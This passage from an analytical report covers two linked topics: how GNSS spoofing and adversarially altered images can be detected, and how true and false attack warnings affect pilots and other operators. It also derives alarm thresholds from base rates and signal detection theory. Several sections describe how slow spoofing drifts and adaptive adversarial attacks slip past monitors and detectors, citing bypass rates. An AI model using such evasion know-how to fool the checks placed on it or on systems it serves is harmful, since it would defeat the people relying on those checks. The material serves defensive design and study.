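Averaging works better, because the average of 100 differences has a spread of only 1 metre. A constant difference of 5 metres then reaches the limit after about 100 seconds, when the position is 50 metres out. The spoofer can respond by shifting the position five times more slowly, at 0.1 metres per second. The difference then settles at 1 metre, and averaging takes about 2,500 seconds (42 minutes) to reach the limit, by which time the position is 250 metres out. Satellite positions also contain small persistent errors that averaging can't remove, and these would hide the slowest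 drifts completely.

Experiments with real detection methods show the same pattern. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a monitor that smoothed these differences, tested on simulated drones. Its threshold was set to give false alarms in 5% of runs without an attack. The monitor detected the attack in all ten runs with a drift of 1 centimetre per second, but in only one of ten at half that speed, hardly better than the false-alarm rate. Ten runs at each speed is a small sample, but the drop is steep.

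Slow manipulation is also hard to detect in time signals. *GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks* (2026) describes a detector for mobile-phone networks that take their timing from satellites. The detector caught more than 95% of attacks that shifted the time by at least 0.5 nanoseconds per second. It performed poorly at 0.1 nanoseconds per second, because the error after the five-minute observation window was only 30 nanoseconds, barely above the noise. The paper recommends a longer window or a comparison with a local oscillator, but a longer window would delay the warning.

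The cross-check is still worth having because it forces the spoofer to work slowly. Half a metre per second adds up to an error of only 150 metres over a five-minute approach, provided that the spoofer did not start earlier in the flight. That is dangerous close to a runway, but a sudden jump could cause a far larger error.

### Physical limits

A check on physical limits compares a series of readings with a model of what the object or instrument can do, and flags changes that should be impossible. Murphy lists abnormal differences between ground speed and airspeed among the effects of interference. Wind can explain only a limited difference. A similar check on a surveillance feed would flag a lorry that becomes a missile launcher from one frame to the next.

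The rate of a receiver's clock changes only slightly from one moment to the next, but counterfeit signals can make it appear to change faster. *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (2025) describes a test that divides each change in the clock's apparent rate by its expected size, squares the results and adds them up over several readings. The test raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold, which the designer sets from the false-alarm rate they will accept. The analysis assumes a stationary receiver, so it doesn't transfer directly to an aircraft.

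Known shapes can serve the same purpose for an AI system. Valentin and colleagues used the corners their network found to calculate the camera's position and orientation, then calculated where the corners should appear from that viewpoint. If the two sets of corners differ too much, the system rejects the network's output. Four corners give eight image coordinates, but the camera's position and orientation have six unknowns, so only two spare measurements are left for detecting an error.

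Checking inputs against physical limits catches careless attackers and many faults. It fails when an attacker keeps the false data plausible, for example with a track that an aircraft could fly or with corners that fit a real runway seen from the wrong place. The test by Valentin and colleagues shares this weakness with RAIM, on which they modelled it.

### Authentication

An authentication check can find that the cryptographic code attached to the data is valid, invalid or missing. An invalid code is strong evidence that the data has changed or that the supposed sender did not produce it. A missing code means little as long as most satellite signals and sensor feeds don't carry one.

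Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, authenticates its navigation messages with a scheme called OSNMA. The satellites attach codes to the messages and release the key for checking each code about 30 seconds later, when it is too late for a forger to use it. This also delays any warning of a forged message. OSNMA protects the content of each message but not its time of arrival, which receivers use to calculate their position. An attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them slightly late can therefore make a receiver calculate a false position even though the codes are valid.

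Murphy lists OSNMA and two other authentication schemes among the ways to make satellite navigation harder to spoof, but they will take time to reach cockpits. The first standard that manufacturers can use to certify receivers with two frequencies and several satellite systems should appear in early 2027.

A valid authentication code shows who sent the data and that nobody altered it on the way, and a display can show this to the user. The data can still be false, however. An aircraft whose navigation had been spoofed would broadcast its false position with a valid signature, and a camera would do the same with a picture of a decoy.

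### Detectors of altered or unfamiliar inputs

When an input can't be checked against a second sensor, a known shape or a signature, as with many surveillance images, designers can use a statistical detector. It scores how unusual the input is, or how unusual the classifier's internal response to it is. Developers set the threshold using clean inputs, often so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of them.

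Such detectors can do well against standard attacks. The detector in *USAD* (2026) caught 96% of inputs altered by one standard method when the alteration was three times the smallest tested, but only 20% at the smallest. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for an alteration that fools both it and the classifier. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten proposed detection methods this way, and that a later study did the same to thirteen more defences.

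By November 2026, detectors had improved but still missed most of these attacks. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked five detectors on three sets of images, with full knowledge of the classifier and each detector. Four used the classifier's confidence or internal activity, and 97% to 100% of successful attacks got past them. The fifth, their own design, was a second classifier called a verifier. The verifier rejects an image if it gives a low probability to the main classifier's label. They trained it on images designed to fool it, and 51% to 57% of attacks got past.

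The verifier was trained on attacks that limit the change to each colour value. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested it on a kind of attack it was not trained on, which limits the total change across the image. About 95% of these attacks got past the verifier on two sets of images, and 38% did on the third. The third set has larger images, with nine times as many pixels if used at full size, so the same total allows less change to each pixel. This may explain the difference. Where 95% of attacks got past, the verifier flagged altered images about as often as clean ones, so its alarms gave no information about whether an image had been altered.

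These tests give the attacker more knowledge than most real opponents would have. Keeping a system's details secret is only a partial defence. When Arce and colleagues attacked a model that estimated the value of wine, attacks prepared on a different network design worked almost as well as attacks made with full knowledge. Having only a third of the training data hampered the attacker more. These attacks targeted the model's predictions, but an opponent could prepare an attack on a detector in the same way.

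A detector can also watch for the attacker's preparations. Someone who cannot see inside a classifier may have to send it many similar images to find an alteration that works, and this pattern can be detected. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an attack designed to evade such detectors succeeded only by adding a lot of noise. This is encouraging for online services, but less so for a military classifier, which the opponent may never be able to query. An opponent without that access would prepare the attack on a substitute and use it once.

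Detectors of fully AI-generated images have similar trouble. Some pass an image through a network that compresses and rebuilds it, then use the errors in the copy to judge whether AI generated the original. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that small alterations to an image greatly reduced these detectors' performance, even when the attacker and defender used different compression networks. The experiments used relatively few images, and the result may not extend to other kinds of detector.

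Detectors also need maintenance, because many read a classifier's internal activity, which changes when an organisation replaces the classifier. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a way to adapt an existing detector to a new classifier, since using the detector unchanged is unreliable. An operator who receives a better classifier could therefore have a worse warning system until somebody adapts and retests the detector.

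### What satellite navigation's terms would mean for a classifier

Satellite navigation has had precise requirements for warnings for decades. The international aviation standards, as quoted by ESA, define integrity as a measure of the trust that users can place in the correctness of information, and include in it the system's ability to give "timely and valid warnings". ESA says designers commonly keep the integrity mechanism completely independent of the parts it checks. A detector that depends on the classifier's own internal activity lacks that independence, and the bypass rates of 97% and above suggest that the practice is sensible.

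Three terms make the requirement measurable. *A Review of the Evolution of the Integrity Methods Applied in GNSS*, by Zabalegui et al., defines the alert limit as the largest error a system may have without issuing a warning. The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error crossing that limit and the alert. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues use "integrity risk" to mean the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit while the check finds nothing wrong.

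The values depend on the operation. An undated guide on SatSleuth, a GPS site, gives typical alarm thresholds of 2 to 7 nautical miles en route and 0.3 to 1 nautical mile on a non-precision approach, where the crew has no precise vertical guidance. It lists times to alarm of 6 to 30 seconds. The 1.8-kilometre error in the drift example is just under 1 nautical mile, so it would be acceptable en route but would exceed all except the loosest of these approach thresholds.

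A classifier's alert limit would have to be a list of the confusions that must never reach the operator without a warning, rather than a distance, because labels do not lie along a scale. A targeting cell might tolerate mistaking a van for a lorry, but it would not tolerate mistaking an ambulance for a missile launcher. People who know the consequences would have to draw up the list, and it would differ between missions.

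A warning would have to come early enough for the operator to act on it before the decision is due. If an analyst has 20 seconds to decide and needs 12 to consult another source, the warning must come within the first 8 seconds. A detector that needs a minute of video would be too slow, however accurate it was.

Integrity risk would be the probability that the aid displays one of the listed confusions without a warning. Suppose an opponent falsifies one image in 1,000, every falsified image produces a dangerous label, and the detector misses 57% of them, as the verifier did on one set of images. At 100 images an hour, the operator would see a dangerous label without a warning about once every 17 or 18 hours. The guide on SatSleuth gives the acceptable risk for navigation as between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million per hour.

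Even a low calculated risk would need careful interpretation, because aviation calculates risk from a list of possible faults and the probability of each. A navigation system can use these to calculate a protection level, an upper bound on its position error that should hold even if a fault goes undetected. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues point out that without such assumptions the protection level is infinite, since some faults don't change the residuals. An opponent will look for those faults. The probability of an attack also depends on the opponent's intentions, which can't be learned from records of equipment failures.

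### What an alarm can establish

All four methods give a degree of evidence that an input is wrong. On the images where 57% of attacks got past the verifier, it flagged about 43% of altered images and 5.5% of clean ones. An alarm was therefore nearly eight times as likely with an altered image as with a clean one, which is useful evidence but far from proof. The absence of an alarm was weak evidence that an image was clean, because it was about 0.6 times as likely with an altered image as with a clean one. To turn either ratio into a probability of attack, the designer also needs the base rate of attacks.

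Stronger evidence that something is wrong doesn't show what caused it. In the navigation example, a sudden difference of 200 metres practically rules out random error, but a failed accelerometer, a faulty satellite clock or a spoofer could have caused it. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues list clock jumps and spoofing together as sources of the same kind of fault. A detector of unfamiliar images may react the same way to fog, a new camera or tampering, and an authentication code can fail because of a reception error or an outdated key.

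The alarm should therefore describe what the check measured, for example that the satellite and inertial positions disagree by 200 metres. Finding the cause takes other information. If several aircraft in the same area report the same displacement at the same time, spoofing is far more likely than simultaneous instrument failures. If only one aircraft in the area has a wrong position, its receiver may be broken.

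## What a warning of a suspected attack does to the operator

When an alarm gives only partial evidence of an attack, the operator has to work out the rest, usually while doing another job. Two research groups seem to have come closest to testing how well people manage this. One gave true and false warnings to pilots in a simulator, and the other gave them to US Air Force officers operating an unmanned ground vehicle. False warnings did noticeable harm in the pilot study but very little in the ground vehicle study.

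### What operators do when nobody warns them

Pilots who meet falsified data without a warning rarely think of an attack. Carroll, Rebensky and Sanchez (2020), in *Examining Pilot Response to Cybersecurity Events on the Flight Deck*, put 36 Boeing 737 pilots through seven simulated scenarios, one of which included a cyber event that produced conflicting information. One pilot suggested a cyber cause unprompted. When the researchers asked directly, five pilots said they had considered one or would, eight were unsure and 23 said no. The pilots mostly treated the event like any other anomaly. Carroll and colleagues think this may be the best response for crews without cyberattack training.

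If ordinary procedures are enough to deal with false readings, a warning of attack adds little except a distraction. But these procedures assume that the instruments are either working or broken, and an attacker who knows the procedure can choose false readings that lead the crew to do something harmful by following it.

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), 30 student pilots flew three simulated flights in a light aircraft with false navigation or speed readings and no warning. They took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. All of them seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. The more experienced students were more likely to radio someone when unsure.

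Students who suspected a broken instrument were reasoning sensibly. In two of the three flights, the researchers falsified the airspeed, which a real Cessna measures from air pressure rather than from GPS.

The study's result on experience also needs correcting. Beginners took 52.3 seconds on average, intermediate students 46.9 and advanced students 42.0. Durieux and colleagues report that this difference is far beyond chance, with an F statistic (the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them) of 221.90 against a threshold of 7.71. Entering the level numbers 1, 2 and 3 as one group and the three average times as the other gives exactly these two figures. The test therefore seems to have compared the level numbers with the times, and it remains unknown whether experience made the students faster.

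In a 1993 model, Judith Orasanu and colleagues classified problems by how clear the cues are and how many responses the procedures prescribe. A low-pressure warning from a hydraulic system, for example, is a clear cue with a checklist to follow. Workload is heaviest when no response exists and the operator has to invent one, especially if the cues are ambiguous. A cyberattack usually has ambiguous cues and no prescribed response.

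Grazioli's 2004 model of how people detect deception has four steps. A person notices something that contradicts their expectations, thinks of possible explanations, tests each one, and combines those that survive into a judgment. Someone who never thinks of deception can't conclude that it is happening. A warning can supply that explanation, but it also does so when there is no attack.

### True and false warnings in a cockpit

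In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) recruited 22 pilots and told them the study was about cockpit design. Each pilot flew an approach to Munich airport by hand five times in a simulator. Two of the flights were tests. The pilots had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before reaching a ground radio beacon.

For half of the pilots, the researchers falsified the beacon on both test flights. At 8 nautical miles from the beacon, the needle that pointed towards it swung by 180 degrees, as it does when an aircraft passes overhead. A pilot who believed the needle would think the aircraft had already passed the turning point and would turn too early. For the other half, the beacon worked normally.

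On one of the two test flights, a controller called each pilot shortly before the point where the needle would swing. The controller said that "it is suspected that your aircraft could be under a cyber-attack", cleared the aircraft to land, and barred further radio contact for security reasons. The warning was true only for pilots with the falsified beacon. On the other test flight, no pilot received a warning.

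After each flight the pilots rated their workload on a NASA questionnaire, which averages six ratings such as mental demand and frustration. One pilot did not meet the entry requirements, which left 21 for the count of wrong turns, and technical problems reduced the workload data to 20:

| | Average workload (0 to 100) | Wrong turns |
|---|---|---|
| **Falsified beacon, no warning (miss)** | 48.9 | 6 of 10 |
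| **Falsified beacon, warning (hit)** | 41.65 | 3 of 10 |
| **Sound beacon, warning (false alarm)** | 36.95 | 3 of 11 |
| **Sound beacon, no warning (correct rejection)** | 24.1 | 0 of 11 |

The false warning raised workload by about 13 points, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000. The true warning lowered workload by about 7 points, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Gontar and colleagues used a one-sided test for this comparison, which counts only a change in the expected direction, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.049). A two-sided test, which they used elsewhere, would have given about 0.10. If both averages are accurate, a warning like this one would have to be true nearly two-thirds of the time to reduce workload overall.

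Gontar and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether the warning matched the instruments. With a true warning, pilots had an explanation when the needle swung too early. A false warning led them to look for a problem when everything was normal, and they had to check the instruments until they could rule it out.

An eye tracker recorded where pilots looked during the 25 seconds after the needle swung, or after the same point on flights with a genuine beacon. With a genuine beacon and no warning, pilots spent 59.7% of their measured attention on the basic flying instruments, which show speed, altitude and attitude. With a false warning, they spent 39.4%. With a falsified beacon and no warning, they spent 35.2%, so a false warning drew almost as much attention away from these instruments as a real attack did. The figure of nearly 60% is the baseline with no attack, although Durieux and colleagues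 cite it as typical of pilots under attack without a warning.

It is unclear where the pilots' attention went. The paper defines the shares for flying, navigation and system displays so that they should add up to 100%. Navigation received 22.7% after a false warning, which, after subtracting the share for flying as well, would leave about 38% for the engine and system displays, compared with 13% when there was neither an attack nor a warning. Yet Gontar and colleagues write that attacks and warnings left pilots no attention for these displays. If the 38% is right, looking at them more was quite reasonable, because the controller had just told the pilots that their systems might be compromised.

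Without a warning, trust in the aircraft's systems averaged 5.49 out of 7 among pilots who received a genuine beacon signal and 3.95 among those who received a falsified one. The warning made no significant difference to trust. Losing some trust after an attack is appropriate, but here the false signal came from a beacon on the ground, and the aircraft was working properly.

Even the true warning was partly wrong in the same way, because it directed pilots to the aircraft's own systems. A warning that named the beacon might have helped more. When the researchers asked pilots afterwards what the controller should have told them, the pilots wanted to know which components the attack affected and what the consequences might be.

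### How much the wrong turns can prove

Pilots made six wrong turns in 21 flights with a warning and six in 21 without one. The true warning seems to have prevented three errors and the false warning to have caused three, so the two effects may have cancelled out in the totals.

Neither effect is statistically significant. Each pilot flew once with a warning and once without, so only pilots who turned correctly on one flight and wrongly on the other can show an effect of the warning. With the intact beacon there were three such pilots, and all three made their wrong turn after the false warning. If the warning made no difference, all three wrong turns would still occur in the same condition one time in four. With the falsified beacon, the totals allow at most three pilots who went wrong only without the warning, which would be equally weak evidence. The experiment is too small to rule out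 either a large effect or no effect.

Gontar and colleagues found significantly more wrong turns with the falsified beacon than with the genuine one, but their test treated 42 flights by 21 pilots as if 42 different pilots had flown them. This makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is.

The pilots with the falsified beacon also had far more experience, averaging 6,063 flight hours against 951 for the others. Random assignment can easily produce such a gap in groups this small. The gap doesn't affect comparisons of the same pilot with and without a warning, but the true warnings went to the more experienced group and the false ones to the less experienced group. Inexperience may therefore explain part of the harm from false warnings. The gap casts less doubt on the finding that the attack caused errors, since the more experienced pilots made most of the errors.

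Pilots with the falsified beacon also saw the same false swing on both test flights. Anyone who worked out the trick on the first flight, or heard the warning then, could use that knowledge on the second. Results from the first test flight alone would avoid this problem, but the paper doesn't report them.

Gontar and colleagues chose the difficulty so that about half the pilots would fail, because a task that everyone passes or everyone fails can't show any effect of a warning. The rate of six wrong turns in ten therefore doesn't estimate how often pilots would fail on real flights.

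### Alerts and suspicion in unmanned vehicles

Researchers at the University of Virginia and their Air Force colleagues examined the effect of such warnings in terms of suspicion. In *The construct of suspicion*, Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield define suspicion as uncertainty, extra thinking (such as looking for other explanations of a discrepancy), and a belief that somebody may intend harm, all occurring together. An operator can therefore distrust an unreliable sensor without suspecting anyone. Bobko and colleagues propose that trust inhibits suspicion and that distrust can trigger it.

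In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (2019), Gay, Horowitz and colleagues put 32 air force officers through eight scenarios with an unmanned ground vehicle. An automated detector called a sentinel was supposed to alert them to cyberattacks but sometimes missed an attack or gave a false alert.

The officers became more suspicious when an attack and an alert occurred together, but not when an alert occurred alone. The researchers scored 95.3% of responses after false alerts as highly desirable. When the sentinel missed an attack, the officers became more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. Their responses also varied a lot. The researchers scored 17.2% of them as less desirable and counted 21.9% as over-reliance on the sentinel.

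All three percentages fit a total of 64 responses, which would mean each officer had two scenarios of each kind. If so, only three responses to false alerts were less than highly desirable, compared with about 25 responses to missed attacks if the two categories of poor response don't overlap.

Gay's 2017 doctoral dissertation, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, describes how an alert might work without itself creating suspicion. The alert prompts the operator to look at more information, and what the operator finds may then raise suspicion. An operator who checks after a false alert finds nothing wrong and carries on, as a designer would want. If an attack is under way, the same check can turn up evidence of it.

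Gay and colleagues also found that more suspicious officers performed worse, but suspicion may not be the cause, because a missed attack both makes the officer suspicious and makes the task harder. Comparing more and less suspicious officers within the same scenario would be a better test.

The relationship between suspicion and speed is also confusing. In the 2019 paper, officers were both more suspicious and slower when the sentinel missed an attack, but Gay reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which, read literally, means that more suspicious officers responded faster. Perhaps the dissertation gave faster responses higher time scores. *Operator Suspicion and Decision Responses to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Ground Vehicle Systems* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2017) also links suspicion to worse responses, but the three publications appear to draw on the same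 experiments, so they shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

The Virginia researchers then planned a study with drones and a much more informative alert. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a sentinel that identifies the damaged subsystem and offers ways to recover. For some of these, it predicts how long recovery will take and how well the system will work afterwards. The pilot can also ignore the alert and continue the mission. The plan had 12 scenarios, three for each combination of attack or no attack and alert or no alert.

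The plan varied ten factors across those 12 scenarios. This design needs few scenarios to measure each factor separately, but it measures combinations poorly, and whether an alert is true depends on the combination of alert and attack. For example, the sentinel would give the pilot a history of past attacks in four of the six scenarios where it was right, but in only two of the six where it was wrong. If pilots did better when the sentinel was right, the history might be part of the reason.

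SERC, a US systems engineering research centre, ran the project. Its *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020) states the main hypothesis that a pilot and sentinel together would choose better recovery solutions than either alone. That could be true even if false alerts did considerable harm.

### Why false warnings did more harm in the cockpit

In the cockpit study, pilots made wrong turns after 27% of false warnings. In the ground vehicle study, about 5% of officers' responses to false alerts were inadequate. A plausible explanation is that only the officers could look for more information. The controller in the cockpit study had barred radio contact, so pilots could not ask what the warning meant. Experienced students in the 2025 spoofing study did use the radio when they were unsure.

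However, Gontar and colleagues point out that the pilots could check by tuning in other beacons or by descending below the cloud and looking outside. But they would have had to do this while flying an approach by hand, with the turn only minutes away. The difference may therefore lie in how much time and effort a check takes the operator, rather than in whether one exists.

A larger experiment on network intrusion supports this refinement. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the work of 123 professional penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their own networks. Each spent a day attacking a simulated network of 50 real machines. For about half of them, the network also held 50 decoys that looked real in a scan but could not be broken into. Some participants in each group read that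 "there may be deception on the network". Here the defenders did the deceiving, but the design has the same four outcomes as the cockpit study.

These participants had a whole day and hundreds of tools for investigating the warning, but it still had drawbacks. Among those who faced decoys, people given the true warning aimed their main attack tool at twice as many decoys (an average of 3.4 rather than 1.7) and first contacted a decoy after 12 minutes rather than 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think they were looking for the deception. One participant wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception". Across both networks, people with the warning also took about 46 minutes longer to aim at their first real machine, but this difference was not statistically significant.

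The false warning may also have done harm. On the network without decoys, people averaged 6.9 success messages from the best-known attack when they got no warning and 3.4 when they got one. The true warning may have had one benefit, since people who faced decoys without it generated 3,015 failure messages, nearly three times as many as any other group, apparently because they kept repeating attacks that could never work. None of these differences was statistically significant.

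A warning can therefore do harm even when the operator has time and tools to investigate it. An attack on a real machine can fail for many ordinary reasons, so a failed attack didn't prove that a machine was a decoy, and participants could keep investigating for a long time. The ground-vehicle officers probably had information that settled the question sooner. A false warning may do little harm when the operator can disprove it quickly without neglecting the main task. This explanation fits all three experiments, but none of them was designed to test it.

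Other explanations are plausible. The pilots had no reason to expect a cyberattack warning in a study of cockpit design, whereas the officers worked with the sentinel over eight scenarios. The pilots who received false warnings were also fairly inexperienced. The measures differ too, because an officer could make a cautious check and still score highly, while a pilot who turned early had failed.

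Chance could also explain much of the gap. With only 11 pilots, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of wrong turns after a false warning runs from about 6% to 61%, so the true rate could be close to the officers' 5%.

A direct test would give all the pilots the same false warning and let only half of them use the radio. If the true rates of wrong turns were 27% without the radio and 5% with it, the test would need about 43 pilots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would measure only the effect of a first false warning, before alert fatigue sets in.

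### From radio beacons to AI classifiers

No experiment seems to have shown people an AI classifier's answer together with a warning that someone may have altered its input. This fits the research gap that Fan and colleagues found.

*When AI Persuades* (2026) describes an experiment on a related attack, in which an AI gave either a right answer with a valid explanation or a wrong answer with a misleading explanation in the same format. The researchers measured how much participants said they trusted it. The attack changed the explanation rather than the input, and neither condition included a warning.

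The cockpit results may not transfer well to classifiers. The falsified beacon made a needle swing obviously too early, and the true warning helped by explaining why. An altered image often looks normal, and the classifier's label may look normal too. An operator who sees nothing odd can't tell a true warning from a false one, so a true warning might increase workload as much as a false alarm did in the cockpit. This prediction comes from the theory of cue clarity, and an experiment could test it fairly easily.

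The prediction should be weaker when the operator has time to look at the original image. If the classifier labels a picture of a turtle as a rifle, the mismatch is as obvious as the early swing of the needle, and the warning explains it. An analyst who sees only the label can't see the mismatch that the warning would explain.

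## Setting the threshold for a warning

A warning can prevent errors but can also cause them if it is false, so a designer has to decide how probable manipulation must be before warning the operator. Engineers often avoid this decision by fixing a tolerable false-alarm rate and then detecting as many attacks as possible at that rate. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) and *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* both do this. The method is convenient because it doesn't require estimates of how common attacks are or how much harm a false alarm does, but whether a warning helps the operator depends on both.

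### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the input is manipulated, given everything known at that moment, including the detector's result. Let b be the gain from warning of a real attack and c the harm of a false alarm, both in the same unit, such as errors prevented or caused. A warning brings the gain b with probability p and the harm c with probability 1 − p, so on average it helps when

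p × b > (1 − p) × c.

Adding p × c to both sides gives p × (b + c) > c. The designer should therefore warn when

p > c ÷ (b + c).

The threshold is 50% if the gain and the harm are equal, and 10% if the gain is nine times the harm. The gain, b, is the difference the warning makes, which may be much less than the damage the attack does. If a warning arrives too late for the operator to act on, b is zero and the warning isn't worth giving, however certain the manipulation is.

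In the cockpit experiment by Gontar and colleagues, a true warning lowered the rate of wrong turns from 0.60 to 0.30, and a false one raised it from zero to about 0.27. The decrease (b) is 0.30 and the increase (c) is 0.273, so the threshold is 0.273 ÷ 0.573, or about 0.48.

These rates are far too uncertain to set policy. If one pilot in each group had turned differently after the warning, the threshold could have been as low as 0.31 or as high as 0.65. Neither effect was statistically significant, so the true gain might be zero, which would make no warning worth giving, or the true harm might be zero, which would make every warning worth giving. The threshold also depends on the unit used for gain and harm, and it is nearly two-thirds when calculated from the workload ratings.

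### From an alarm to a probability

Most detectors give an alarm rather than a probability. Tests show how often the alarm sounds for manipulated inputs and how often for sound ones, and Bayes' rule combines these two rates with the base rate:

predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate).

A detector might examine its input in windows of fixed length, catch 95% of attacks and give a false alarm in 1% of windows with no attack. These figures are realistic, at least for the faster attacks on the timing detector in *GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks*, which had a false-alarm rate of 0.8% to 0.9%.

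Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of the windows without one. If one window in 1,000 contains an attack, the detector gives 95 true alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 windows, so about 9% of its alarms are true. If one window in five contains an attack, it gives 19,000 true alarms and 800 false ones, and about 96% are true.

According to the cockpit figures, passing on alarms that are right only 9% of the time would do more harm than good. Catching every attack would hardly help, since it would add only five true alarms. For 48% of alarms to be right at this base rate, while still catching 95% of attacks, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%, which would leave roughly 100 false alarms and 95 true ones.

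If one five-minute window in 1,000 contains an attack, a system in continuous operation faces an attack every three and a half days on average. Many places must have a much lower base rate, so their false-alarm rate would have to be lower still.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates what share of alarms would be true on a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, about 2% would be true. Lowering the hit rate to 70% while keeping the false-alarm rate at one in 100,000 would reduce the share of true alarms only from two-thirds to 58%.

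Axelsson also thought that most operators would stop trusting a system long before half of its alarms were false. The evidence came from experiments in power stations, mills and similar plants, because nobody had yet run such experiments on intrusion detection. If Axelsson is right, the break-even rule should be applied with care, because b depends on operators acting on the warning. A designer who warns whenever the probability passes 48% may get many false alarms, and operators may start to ignore them. The gain that justified the threshold would then shrink.

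### Sensitivity and threshold

In signal detection theory, a detector's sensitivity is how well it can tell manipulated inputs from sound ones, and its threshold is how much evidence it needs before it gives an alarm. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the theory measures the two independently and applies equally to a machine, a person or both together.

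In the standard version, the detector gives every input a score. Scores for sound inputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for manipulated inputs follow a normal distribution with the same spread but a higher mean, d′ ("d-prime"), which measures sensitivity. For a detector with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33 and d′ is 3.97.

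Raising the threshold to 3.09 cuts false alarms to 0.1%, but it also cuts hits from 95% to 81%. To have 0.1% false alarms and 95% hits, the detector would need a d′ of about 4.7. Reaching that would take a better sensor, another source of data or a better way of combining the existing sources, because changing the threshold doesn't affect d′.

Provan and Zhu (2026) give an example of the last approach in *An Inspection Game for Monitor Design Against GNSS Timing Attacks*. They studied a generator that has separated from the power grid but must stay in step with it, using two clocks set by satellite. A spoofer who makes the clocks disagree by 0.56 milliseconds can put the generator 10 degrees out of phase, the limit they assume for reconnecting safely. They asked how far apart operators could space independent checks of the clocks and still have at least a 50% chance of detecting any specified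 successful attack, with a false-alarm probability of 0.1%. Analysing all the monitors together with the grid measurements allowed intervals 1.1 to 8.4 times as long as checking each monitor separately did.

When a detector gives a score, the designer can apply the break-even rule to each score instead of to all alarms as a group. The alarm should sound when the score is at least (c ÷ b) × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate times as likely with a manipulated input as with a sound one. For the detector with a d′ of 3.97, this gives the following settings:

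| Base rate | b compared with c | Best false-alarm rate | Hit rate | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 times (cockpit figures) | 0.01% | 61% | 85% |
| 1 in 5 | 1.1 times (cockpit figures) | 1.0% | 95% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 times | 1.5% | 96% | 6% |
| 1 in 5 | 500 times | 22% | 99.9% | 53% |

The original false-alarm rate of 1% is almost exactly right for a place with attacks in one in five windows, but about 100 times too high for the quiet place. In the first row, 85% of warnings are true, which is more than the break-even probability of 48%, because only the weakest alarm has to reach that probability and most alarms are stronger.

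The table is accurate only if detector scores follow a normal distribution even at the extremes, and real detectors' scores may not. Low false-alarm rates also take a long time to confirm. At a rate of 0.01%, a detector with five-minute windows would have to run for most of a year without an attack to produce ten false alarms.

The operator is a second stage of detection. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed the automated monitor and the person it alerts as one system, so the best threshold for the machine depends on what the person does next. If the operator can check another source after an alarm, a low predictive value may be acceptable. For example, if an independent check confirms 90% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms, a confirmation would raise the probability of an attack from 9% to 46%.

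However, people don't combine the two stages perfectly. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people adjust their own threshold after an aid's diagnosis, but by less than they should. A designer who assumes ideal operators will therefore overestimate how well the combined system will perform.

### Different thresholds for different places and missions

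The break-even probability depends only on the gain and the harm, but the score at which the alarm should sound also depends on the base rate. That score should therefore change as an aircraft flies from a quiet region into one with active spoofing. A worldwide average base rate is of little use because spoofing is concentrated in a few regions. If analysts learn that an opponent has moved a transmitter into an area, the estimated base rate there should rise, making the detector more sensitive before the first attack.

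Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, calculated how the best policy changes with the base rate of intrusions. They used a detector much like one that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had evaluated in 1998, and assumed that failing to respond to an intrusion was 500 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. When fewer than about one session in 15 million was an intrusion, the best policy was to ignore every alarm. When more than about 0.7% were, the best policy was to treat every session as an intrusion, even without an alarm.

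Between those limits, administrators should follow the alarm, but the best setting still changed with the base rate of intrusions. At the lowest base rates, the best setting had a false-alarm rate of 0.002% and a hit rate of 60%. At the base rate in DARPA's simulated air force network (43 intrusions in 660,000 sessions), it had a false-alarm rate of 0.015% and a hit rate of 72%.

The cockpit equivalent of treating every session as an intrusion is to stop using satellite position throughout a region. Crews should do this where spoofing is common and dangerous enough, and a warning every few minutes would then add nothing.

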